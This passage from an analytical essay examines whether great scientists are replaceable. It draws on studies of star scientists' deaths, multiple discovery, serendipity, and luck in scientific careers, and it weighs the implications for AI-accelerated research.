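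The second paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined what happened to the star's subject. Its title comes from a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck, who thought new ideas win when their opponents die rather than when they change their minds. This time the sample was 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, whether suddenly or after an illness. An algorithm that compares the wording and keywords of papers identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had been working. The researchers matched them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had survived.

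Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% in the affected subfields, compared with the matched ones. This drop is bigger than in the earlier study, perhaps because some collaborators turned to other subjects, which would lower their output in the subfield more than their output overall. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. This increase kept growing and, after five years, fully offset the collaborators' decline.

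The new papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% for long-run citations, but no more papers in the bottom quarter. Most of the authors were outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than the star's old competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and were less likely to cite the star. They did not usually overturn what researchers in the field already believed.

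Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders with good ideas held back until a star died because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Deliberate obstruction seems an unlikely explanation, since only three of the 452 stars had sat on federal grant panels in the five years before their deaths, and only another three had edited journals. In line with the authors' view, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations. After the death of a less cited star, it rose by only 4%, which could be due to chance. There were also signs that fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators wrote many of the journals' editorials or held much of the field's funding.

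### Did science as a whole lose or gain?

The 2019 results don't show that science does better without its stars. Total publication in the affected subfields rose by about 5% after a star's death, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. It also excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death, and including them would make the figure lower.

Azoulay and colleagues found no increase in the total number of papers the outsiders published across all subjects. The new work replaced papers they would otherwise have written elsewhere. Nobody knows whether those other papers would have been just as good or only routine, and Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on society's welfare ambiguous.

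The timing of the deaths also matters, because the median star died at 61, when many scientists have already made their most important discoveries. A death at 30 might have a very different effect. The boost from outsiders was largest where the star's line of research had been losing momentum, so the comparison is partly between newcomers and a programme in decline. Age doesn't fully explain the boost, though, because most of it came from stars who died relatively young.

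These stars were also far more numerous than the people in the argument from history. The researchers drew them from a pool of almost 13,000, about 5% of American academic life scientists, and picked them for achievements such as large grants, many citations or membership of a national academy. They were successful heads of laboratories, but few compared with Newton or von Neumann. Most worked within a settled framework, where an able outsider could take up the next problem. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who invent new frameworks.

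Still, the evidence shows that exceptional scientists are not interchangeable with ordinary ones. Losing a star hurt a department far more than losing an ordinary scientist, and coauthors never fully recovered from a star's death. The evidence also shows that when a scientist is absent, universities hire different people and other researchers move into subjects they would otherwise have left alone. Because of these adjustments, removing a star can do lasting damage to a group while changing total output much less.

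All the studies compare places or fields that lost or gained scientists with others that did not, so any benefit that reaches both equally cancels out. That hidden benefit could be much larger than the effects the studies measure. John von Neumann, the most cited mathematician in Waldinger's data, was among the scientists driven out of German universities. In 1945, in the United States, he wrote an influential description of how to design a computer. Computers eventually helped mathematicians in both Berlin and Princeton, and that shared gain would not show up in a comparison of the two cities.

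## Would the great discoveries have been made soon anyway?

The world would probably have had von Neumann's computer design without von Neumann, although comparing Berlin with Princeton can't show this. He wrote the description after long discussions with J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers of an early American computer, who later complained that they had thought of the design's main idea first. Historians have also collected many cases of multiple discovery, in which people or groups independently make the same discovery at about the same time. Each one's work shows roughly what would have happened without the others. If most discoveries are like this, a genius mainly brings them forward by a few years, which would help explain why nobody sees a jump in the pace of progress.

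### Are inventions inevitable?

In 1922 the Columbia sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Bell and Gray both invented the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention may become inevitable once its ingredients exist. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric train, and Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

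Ogburn and Thomas were loose about what counted as the same discovery. Their list includes the principle of hydrostatics, which they credit to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics attacked the paper for being imprecise about when two ideas are the same. Still, many good cases remain.

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have a single discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as calling single discoveries the "residual cases, requiring special explanation". In his view, most of them have only one discoverer because everyone else stopped looking once the result was published. Merton supported his proposal by arguing that scientists worry so much about priority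 because they know others are close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this among his more plausible arguments.

But scientists may overestimate how likely rivals are to beat them. For *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) surveyed 822 structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The biologists put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, when it was actually about 3%.

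Merton still thought geniuses were important. He went through about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers and found 32 discoveries that 30 other scientists, between them, had also made. Some of these scientists, like Hermann von Helmholtz, were geniuses themselves, and others were merely talented. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, therefore described a genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists".

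Merton also warned that such discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many people tried and failed. So they don't know how many scientists must work on a problem, or how able they must be, before someone is likely to solve it within a given time.

### Four famous cases

Newton worked out the main ideas of calculus in 1665 and 1666 and showed them to only a few people. Leibniz developed his own version in 1675 and published it in 1684, while Newton published no full account until 1704. In 1713 the Royal Society circulated a report, largely written by Newton, accusing Leibniz of plagiarism. Historians now generally accept that the two men worked independently, though they disagree about how similar the two inventions were. Newton thought in terms of moving quantities, and Leibniz created a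 system of symbols that mathematicians still use. Without Newton, calculus would have been delayed very little, because mathematicians on the Continent learned it from Leibniz. Without Leibniz, the delay might have been up to 20 years. Without either man, it would presumably have been longer, although Fermat, Barrow and Gregory had already solved many of the separate problems.

Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and wrote a long essay about it in 1844, but didn't publish it. Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858. Both men got the idea after reading Thomas Malthus on population, and *Progression of the Inevitable* suggests that if Darwin had died on his voyage, we would now celebrate Wallace as the sole genius behind the theory. Darwin's death would again have delayed the bare idea by about zero years.

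Persuading other biologists might have taken much longer. Few people took any notice when colleagues read out Darwin's and Wallace's papers in July 1858. Darwin made biologists confront the idea the following year with *On the Origin of Species*, which presented evidence he had gathered over twenty years. The historian Peter Bowler has argued that without Darwin, natural selection would have had little influence until the early twentieth century. A Scottish landowner, Patrick Matthew, had published the idea in 1831, in a book about growing timber for warships, and almost nobody noticed. Estimates of the delay therefore range from nothing to about half a century, depending on whether "discovery" means the idea or its acceptance.

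It seems a fair guess that special relativity would have come one to five years later without Einstein. The LessWrong discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* tentatively suggests that nobody else was near it, because Lorentz and Poincaré had had the mathematics for 20 years without understanding it. But Lorentz published the key equations in nearly their final form only in 1904, and Poincaré presented a corrected version in June 1905, a few weeks before Einstein submitted his paper. In 1953 the historian Edmund Whittaker gave Lorentz and Poincaré most of the credit. Most historians since have disagreed, because both men kept the ether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light, while Einstein saw that physicists could drop it and had to rethink time. Near the end of his life, Einstein wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

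General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, might not have been found soon without him. The mathematician David Hilbert did submit a paper on the subject on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his final equations. But in the 1990s historians found printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, dated December, that did not contain the equations in their final form. Part of a page is missing from the proofs, so some scholars still dispute what Hilbert had. Einstein had also lectured at Hilbert's university that summer, and Hilbert was working from Einstein's ideas, so his paper is weak evidence that someone else would have found the theory without Einstein.

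Without Einstein, physicists would have had only weak reasons to look for a new theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit drifted slightly in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain, but few people thought this was urgent. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory by 1913, but it predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly. Another route to Einstein's equations starts from particle physics and does not assume curved space. Richard Feynman taught it in the early 1960s, but he already knew the answer. The physicist Leopold Infeld recalled that Einstein agreed others would soon have found special relativity, but doubted that anyone would yet have found general relativity. Without him, general relativity could plausibly have come ten to fifty years later.

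### Mendel's 34 years

Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, after growing thousands of pea plants in a monastery garden. Biologists took up the subject only in 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results. The case is better evidence of a long delay than of multiple discovery, which is how Ogburn and Thomas classified it. For 34 years nobody else saw the pattern, although the experiments required little more than a garden and arithmetic. Darwin crossed two kinds of snapdragon and counted 88 plants with ordinary flowers and 37 with unusual ones, close to Mendel's ratio of three to one, but he did not recognize the pattern.

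Mendel may nevertheless have had little effect on history. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* pointed out that a long period of neglect is about the only way to confirm that nobody else was close to a discovery, but a neglected discovery has had no influence. If Mendel had never lived, genetics would probably still have begun around 1900. Some historians also doubt that he was looking for general laws of heredity. They think he was studying plant hybrids, and that the geneticists of 1900 read their own ideas into his paper.

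One candidate from the same discussion is Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, which sets limits on how much data a channel can carry. The nearest earlier work was about 20 years old, and apparently nobody had come much closer in between. It is a good candidate because engineers used the theory straight away. But Norbert Wiener published a similar measure of information in the same year, though without Shannon's main theorems. Once Shannon had published, nobody had reason to discover the rest independently, so we can't tell how long that would have taken.

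### Apples and blindfolds

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to go beyond individual stories. In his analogy, 1,000 blindfolded men each reach up at random and grab one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The men are discoverers and the apples are possible discoveries. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with two or more, and some with none. A formula called the Poisson distribution predicts how many apples have each number of hands.

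Merton's collection contained 264 multiple discoveries, and Price's tree has the same number of apples with two or more hands on them.

| Number of discoverers | Apples in Price's model | Discoveries in Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

A man who has grabbed an apple will find, on average, about one other hand on it, but 368 of the 1,000 men have an apple to themselves. In general, if the expected number of other discoverers is *m*, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery is *e*⁻ᵐ, where *e* is about 2.718. That chance is 61% if *m* is one half, 37% if *m* is 1, and 5% if *m* is 3.

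The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this model in two studies, which he summarises in *Select Publication Abstracts*. In 1978 he found that it could predict almost all of the variation in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that discoveries are not probable enough to be inevitable, since the model implies that people miss a large share of them, like the 368 apples that nobody touched. In 1979 he examined 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the patterns best, followed by the idea that discoveries are "in the air", and individual genius explained them least well.

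A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the collections contain only discoveries with at least two discoverers. The model estimates the first two rows of the table from the others. If history also contained 10,000 discoveries that only one person could ever have made, Merton's collection would be the same, and the estimate of *m* would be far too high. Historians are also more likely to search for forgotten rivals when a discovery is famous, and if they count loosely similar ideas as the same discovery, they will count too many rivals.

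Other errors make the count of multiples too low. Simonton thought collectors had missed a great many, especially those with only two or three discoverers. Publication also discourages later discoverers, so a count of nearly simultaneous discoverers leaves out anyone who would have made the discovery ten years later. Merton found eleven discoveries with six or more discoverers, but the model predicts about one (last row of the table). Some problems must attract far more people than others, so a single value of *m* can't describe them all.

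### Scooped papers and idea twins

A better estimate would count how many of a field's projects had a rival. This is possible in structural biology because journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the databank keeps it secret until the paper is due to appear, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases where two teams had uploaded the same molecule before either could have seen the other's result. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects.

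Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, developed an algorithm that searches the life sciences literature for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, as people do when two teams deserve credit for the same finding. It identified 10,927 pairs of "idea twins", many of them published back to back in the same journal. The pairs are useful for studying why one twin succeeds and the other doesn't, but they can't show how common twins are, because the method only detects papers with enough citations and enough freely available text around those citations.

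Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews these studies and several others. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. From figures like these, Clancy estimates a 2 to 3% chance that someone else will independently produce the same result as a typical piece of research. Duplication seems even rarer among patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

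Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped a project. If the chance of somebody else publishing the idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67%. At 2.5% a year, it would take about 27 years for the chance that somebody has published it to reach 50%. This is very different from Merton's view that nearly every discovery has other people on their way to making it.

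But the calculation may be too pessimistic about structural biology. The 3% chance that Hill and Stein measured covers only the few months between submission and publication. Over a year it would be nearer 9%, and the chance of nobody finding the structure within 20 years would fall to about 15%. The 9% figure probably overstates the long-run rate, because rival teams often start at the same time for the same reason, such as a new method. Duplicated effort is also more likely than in most fields, because protein structures have one right answer and everyone can see which ones are missing.

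The great discoveries also differ from typical papers. In structural biology, discoveries with two finders received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year. If so, it has an even chance of being found within about six and a half years, and a 12% chance of remaining unfound after 20. Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that many of the exceptions began with an accident.

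A discovery is likely to be made soon anyway only if people can recognise beforehand that it is important. Dozens of laboratories will study a protein that causes a disease, but hardly anyone else was studying the ratios of traits in pea plants when Mendel did. Clancy thinks the discoveries most easily missed are those that look minor until someone has made them.

Wars have also separated scientists for long enough to see whether they would find the same things. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians went decades without finding some of each other's results. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned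 that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems. Nobody has checked how many of the most important Soviet results had American equivalents, which would be the most useful comparison for this question.

### Replaceable by whom?

The evidence supports a limited version of the argument from history. Without their most famous discoverers, other people would probably have discovered calculus, natural selection and special relativity within a few years, and the same seems true of many other major discoveries. General relativity and information theory might have taken decades. For most ordinary papers, there may have been nobody else about to publish the same result, though losing any one of them would rarely have mattered.

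But the people who could have replaced Newton, Darwin and Einstein were Leibniz, Wallace and Poincaré, who were exceptional themselves. A short delay shows that one exceptional person could replace another, but it isn't evidence about whether less able people would have made the same discoveries. Testing that would require a case where everyone of that ability was missing at once, and there has never been one. Merely talented scientists did match some of Kelvin's discoveries, which is weak evidence that less able people could sometimes do the same work. But each of them matched only a few, and Merton's count of 30 such scientists leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

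A short delay also doesn't show that adding many more such people would achieve little. Suppose 100 people can solve a problem, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it in any year. The expected wait is about ten years. If one of them dies, the wait rises by about five weeks, and a historian would conclude that the person hardly mattered. Under the same assumptions, increasing the number of able people to 10,000 cuts the wait from ten years to about five weeks. AI developers can copy a trained system as many times as their computers allow, so building one as able as Poincaré would be more like adding 9,900 people than adding one.

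This example assumes that the copies try different approaches and already have everything they need. The sceptics' best reply is to challenge the second assumption. When two people make a discovery within months of each other after centuries in which nobody did, something new has probably just made it possible. Special relativity could hardly have come before Maxwell's theory of light in the 1860s, and the experiments that cast doubt on the ether came two decades later. Ten thousand Einsteins in 1800 would have had to do all of that work first. They might have done it much faster than nineteenth-century scientists did, but the interval between Poincaré's paper and Einstein's doesn't show how much faster.

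Some discoveries were possible long before anyone made them. Botanists were crossing plants systematically by the 1760s, and mathematicians had worked out the necessary probability theory half a century earlier. Someone who thought of counting the offspring could perhaps have found Mendel's ratios a hundred years before he did.

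## How much of discovery is luck?

Many discoveries began with accidents, such as a spill or a contaminated dish. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel uses this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He grants that intelligence has advantages over evolution, since an intelligent researcher can think ahead, run experiments and copy other people's solutions. But he argues that intelligence and evolution "both rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty", because nobody can aim at an unknown unknown. He also suspects that dramatic improvements in intelligence would depend on discovering unknown unknowns. If so, even a very able machine would have to wait for lucky accidents, as people do.

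### Kinds of luck

Serendipity is the discovery of something valuable that the researcher wasn't looking for or found through an unplanned event. The writer Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754, after a tale about three princes who kept finding things they weren't seeking. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) collects more than 100 cases, starting from Merton's private archive, and sorts them by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and by which problem the discovery solved.

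Sometimes an accident solves the problem a researcher is already working on. Charles Goodyear spent about ten years trying to make heat-resistant rubber before he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. Sometimes research on one problem solves another, as when Pfizer tested Viagra as a treatment for angina and found that it treated erectile dysfunction. People with no research question can also solve an existing problem. In 1947 a doctor gave a new antihistamine to a patient with hives, and she mentioned that the ride to her appointment had not made her sick as it usually did, which suggested that the drug prevented motion sickness.

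A finding may also become useful only later. In 1903 the French chemist Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken pieces stayed together, because a film of cellulose nitrate had dried on the inside. He later learned that flying glass was injuring people in car accidents, and used his observation to make safety glass. Kruel's comparison with evolution works badly here. Natural selection generally favours a mutation only if it is useful straight away, whereas Bénédictus could remember the flask until he found a use for it.

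Some accidental discoveries could have been made by planned experiment. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall was trying to grow bacteria from the stomachs of patients with gastritis. Staff at his laboratory threw the dishes away after two days, because the bacteria they expected grow that fast. Then he left some dishes in the incubator over a long Easter weekend, and after five days the bacteria had grown. Anyone who had tried different waiting times would have found the same thing.

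The biologist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness" for this reason. He pointed out that many careful scientists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, always under the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were less careful about where they put their dishes, and so discovered that daylight helps the bacteria survive. Kruel similarly suggests that noise in the human brain helps people depart from the obvious approach. But this gives people little advantage over machines, because programmers can easily add random variation to a computer's search.

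### Penicillin

In the summer of 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming went on holiday and left some dishes of staphylococci in his London laboratory. When he came back, a mould had contaminated one dish and the bacteria around the mould were dying. The discovery took a good deal of luck. Penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing, so the mould had to establish itself first. Ronald Hare, a former colleague of Fleming's, later found that he could reproduce the effect if a cool spell came before warmer weather, and records showed that London had such a spell that summer.

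Fleming was unusually well prepared to notice the dish. A few years earlier, a drop from his runny nose had fallen on some bacteria and dissolved them, which led him to discover an antibacterial enzyme called lysozyme. Yaqub thinks this experience made him more alert.

Penicillin might have been discovered without an accident. *Scientific Creativity* defines major serendipitous discoveries as highly useful ideas that nobody would have tried on purpose or had any reason to expect to work. It gives penicillin as an example, on the grounds that nobody then knew moulds could kill bacteria. But according to *The virtue of innovation*, John Burdon Sanderson and Joseph Lister had both observed the effect 58 years earlier, and a book with a 60-page section on how bacteria are inhibited had just come out. Scientists could have searched for antibiotics deliberately, as Selman Waksman's laboratory did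 when it began testing soil microbes systematically in 1939. By 1943 it had found streptomycin.

Fleming published his observation in 1929, but he couldn't purify penicillin, which was unstable, and he mostly moved on. About ten years later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford chose it from the literature for a planned study of natural antibacterial substances. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract it. In May 1940 the team infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. In 1941 the team treated a policeman with a severe infection. He improved until the penicillin ran out, and then he died.

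Fleming had never given penicillin to an infected animal. A more persistent researcher might have done so in 1929 and saved many years, although nobody knows whether Fleming's crude extracts would have worked.

The Oxford team next needed to make enough penicillin, and took the problem to a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Scientists there found that adding corn-steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, raised the yield about tenfold. *The virtue of innovation* calls this "equally serendipitous". But the laboratory's job was to find uses for farm products, and it tried the liquor in many fermentations, so the main piece of luck was that penicillin had come to Peoria.

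Then Mary Hunt, a laboratory aide, brought in a mouldy cantaloupe from a fruit market. Yaqub reports that its mould was 3,000 times as potent as Fleming's, though other accounts attribute much of that gain to mutants scientists later made from it with radiation. The laboratory was already testing moulds from many parts of the world. It was luck that the best one came from a local melon, but a search that large had a good chance of finding a better mould than Fleming's somewhere.

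### X-rays and the cosmic microwave background

In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating other physicists' experiments with a discharge tube, a glass tube with most of the air removed and an electric current passing through it. He noticed a glow on a nearby screen, caused by a new kind of radiation, now called X-rays. Others had already produced X-rays by accident. William Crookes found that photographic plates stored near his tubes went foggy, and complained to the manufacturer. Two men in Philadelphia took an X-ray picture in 1890 without realising it. Röntgen investigated the glow for about seven weeks before he published.

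In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two astronomers at Bell Labs, could not get rid of a faint hiss in their radio antenna. They were picking up the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. George Gamow's group had predicted it almost two decades earlier, but Penzias and Wilson didn't know about the prediction. They understood the hiss only after contacting physicists at Princeton, who were building a receiver to look for this radiation. So the accident mainly affected who found the radiation, and probably brought the discovery forward by only a year or two.

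### Attempts to measure luck

Estimates of the share of discoveries that involve luck range from about 6% to 70%, mostly because researchers count different things. Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, searched three books and a paper for accounts of drugs discovered with the help of chance. They counted a drug only if there was both an accident and a person who understood it. They found 84, or 5.8% of the 1,437 drugs on the market. When they added drugs with a similar chemical structure and the same use, the share rose to 24.1% overall and was 35.2% for cancer drugs.

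The 24.1% includes 21 derivatives of penicillin, most of which chemists made on purpose. It is a fair measure of how many drugs can be traced back to an accident, but it overstates how much of the work was luck. The list also contains imatinib, a leukaemia drug that is a standard example of deliberate design, presumably because it later proved useful against another cancer. The 5.8% is probably too low, because many scientists leave accidents out of their papers. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* found that purely serendipitous discoveries were relatively rare in its field. Most discoveries began with a lucky observation, often in laboratory animals, which led to planned trials in patients.

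*Predictable serendipity* (2026) examined more than 750 major discoveries from all of science and found reports of a serendipitous moment in about one in six. *Scientific Creativity* cites earlier analyses that put the figure at about one in four. *Predictable serendipity* also argues that these accidents usually happen soon after someone invents a powerful new tool, and that other people with the same tool could have made the same discovery. The discovery of the first planet outside the solar system fits this argument, because astronomers made it with a new spectrograph. The discovery of X-rays fits less well, because physicists had by then been using similar tubes for about twenty years.

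Studies of research grants give much higher figures. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which labels each grant with the diseases and topics it covers. They trained software to label the resulting papers in the same way, then compared the labels in 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one label that the grant lacked. Merging similar labels reduced the figure to 58%.

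"Unexpected" here means only that a paper had at least one label that its grant lacked, and grants have about six labels on average. Many papers had more than one grant, so the pairs include only about 716,000 different papers, and a topic missing from one grant may have been the whole purpose of another. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, which draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, gives failure and curiosity as well as serendipity as reasons for changing course.

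The economist Bhaven Sampat followed NIH research further, to drugs and patents. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that nearly half of the drugs he studied could be traced to a grant in a different disease area. Among drugs that were based on patents owned by NIH researchers and came from a disease-focused grant, the figure was 23%. Sampat acknowledges that this isn't always luck, since parts of the NIH fund basic research in the hope that it will be useful elsewhere.

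In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings at leading molecular biology laboratories and found that roughly half of their results were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed a mistake in the method first, and looked for a new explanation mainly when the unexpected result recurred. Surprises therefore seem to be very common in some fields, even though serendipitous discoveries are rare.

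### Accidents and recognition

Suppose a field runs 1,000 experiments a year, and 1% of them, or ten, produce an accident that would be valuable if anyone recognised it. If researchers recognise 5% of these accidents, the field makes one accidental discovery every two years. If they become able enough to recognise 50%, it makes five a year, ten times as many, even though the accidents are as random as before. Recognising every accident would give ten a year, and the field could exceed that only by running more experiments or choosing better ones.

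Even if Kruel is right that novelty depends on luck, greater intelligence could still speed up discovery a great deal. The size of the speedup depends on what share of valuable accidents people already recognise. If they recognise half, perfect recognition would only double the number of discoveries.

Nobody knows what share of people who see a lucky accident recognise its importance, though several stories suggest that the share is low. Many scientists had operated on African clawed frogs before Michael Zasloff noticed that their wounds rarely became infected and found a new antimicrobial substance in their skin. About 500 people watched William Ramsay demonstrate glowing gases at a lecture, according to Yaqub, and only Georges Claude saw that neon could make a commercial light. These stories are a biased sample, because people like to retell cases where one person saw what everyone else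 had missed. But accidents that nobody recognised leave no story, so the true share could be even lower than the stories suggest.

Recognizing a valuable accident also takes work. If half of the 1,000 results are surprising, as in Dunbar's laboratories, the ten valuable accidents are among 500 surprises, and repeating each surprising experiment once would take another 500 experiments. Researchers therefore need research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Better taste would help the field find more of the ten without spending so much time on surprises caused by contaminated samples and broken equipment.

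A very able machine could also look for old accidents that people missed. At 5% recognition, the imaginary field misses 380 valuable accidents in 40 years. If half of them survive in papers and notebooks, and the machine recognises half of those, it makes 95 discoveries without running any new experiments. The field would have needed 190 years to make that many by accident at its old rate. Other researchers would already have found some of the 95 by another route. The burst would also happen only once, and the machine would then depend on new experiments again.

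### Luck over a whole career

Measuring how much of a scientist's success is luck requires looking at a long career rather than a single discovery. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and measured each paper by its citations in the ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won it for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

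Most physicists wrote their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first one. When the researchers randomly shuffled the papers within each career, they saw the same pattern. The number of papers physicists wrote at each stage could explain the timing, even if they did no better work when young.

Physicists whose best paper was highly cited also tended to have more citations for their other papers, which wouldn't happen if they differed only in luck and in how many papers they wrote. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed a simple model in which a paper's impact is *Q* × *p*. Everyone draws *p*, the potential of the project, from the same distribution, while *Q* is specific to each scientist and stays roughly constant. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. With that many papers, someone with a *Q* of 1.2 can expect about 30 citations for their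 best paper, and someone with a *Q* of 10 can expect about 250.

By the model's estimates, differences in *Q* account for only about 18% of the variation in citations between papers (measured on a logarithmic scale), and differences in *p* account for the other 82%. But good and bad draws of *p* mostly cancel out over a career, so if scientists each write 50 papers, *Q* accounts for about 92% of the variation in their average results. Scientists can have little idea which of their papers will succeed, even though some scientists reliably do much better than others.

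*p* combines luck with everything else that varies between one person's papers, including effort and the choice of topic. Whatever stays the same across those papers is part of *Q*, which may therefore reflect a good university or a famous name as well as ability. Sinatra and colleagues tested several explanations for the differences in *Q* and found no simple one. They studied only people who had stayed in physics for decades, so their results may not hold for those who left early.

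Later research broadly supports random timing, with some exceptions. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in films, songs and books. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found it holds for scientists in general but not for American university researchers in the years around tenure. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's hits tend to come close together, which suggests people sometimes work at a higher level for a while.

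*Scientific elite revisited* (2020) reports that Nobel laureates' important papers follow the random pattern, except for the prize-winning work, which tends to come early in their careers. This could be partly because the committee often waits decades to award the prize and gives it only to living people.

A more basic objection is that citations themselves can be a matter of luck. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites evidence that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from the reference lists of other papers. A paper that happens to gain a few early citations will attract more, whatever its quality. The 2021 paper argues that an improved version of this copying model could also explain what Sinatra and colleagues found.

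### Amodei's reading of biology

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Kruel's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were "a lot more talented, creative researchers".

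He gives several reasons. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, "often the same people repeatedly", which suggests skill rather than random search. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. He says biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are often small and neglected, so money can't be the main thing holding discovery back. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many people could work on them at once.

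Repeated success is good evidence against pure luck. If 10,000 equally able researchers with equal resources made 50 great discoveries at random, the chance that any of them made two would be only about 12%. Fleming's two discoveries also fit Amodei's view, since each began with a contaminated dish that most bacteriologists would probably have thrown away.

But unequal resources could produce the same pattern. If 100 of the 10,000 researchers were no more skilful than the rest but ran half of all the experiments, they would make about 25 of the 50 discoveries, and a few of them would probably make two. Early success does bring resources. In 2018 Thijs Bol and two colleagues studied young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant, and so were probably about equally good. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money. People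 who make several discoveries may well be more skilful, but part of their record probably comes from the resources their first discovery brought them.

CRISPR is a weaker example than Amodei suggests. In 1987 a team in Osaka noticed strange repeated DNA in a bacterium and wrote that they didn't know what it was for. Nobody knew it was part of an immune system until 2005, when three groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses. A food company confirmed this in 2007 using bacteria that make yoghurt. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to use the system to cut any chosen piece of DNA. So it took about five years, not 25, to turn CRISPR into a tool once it was understood.

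For much of the time before 2005, even a brilliant biologist would have struggled to make the connection, because databases contained the DNA of very few viruses. Biologists in the 1980s also came across many unexplained pieces of DNA and had no way of knowing that this one would be worth years of work. Still, greater ability could have saved some of the time. Francisco Mojica, who led one of the three groups, spent about two years trying to get his result published because several journals rejected it.

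Amodei's tenfold estimate also combines two changes, because a much larger number of talented researchers would both recognise more of what they saw and run more experiments. In the imaginary field with ten valuable accidents a year, better recognition alone could increase discoveries tenfold only if people now miss at least nine of the ten.

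## Why has overall progress not jumped as the number of researchers grew?

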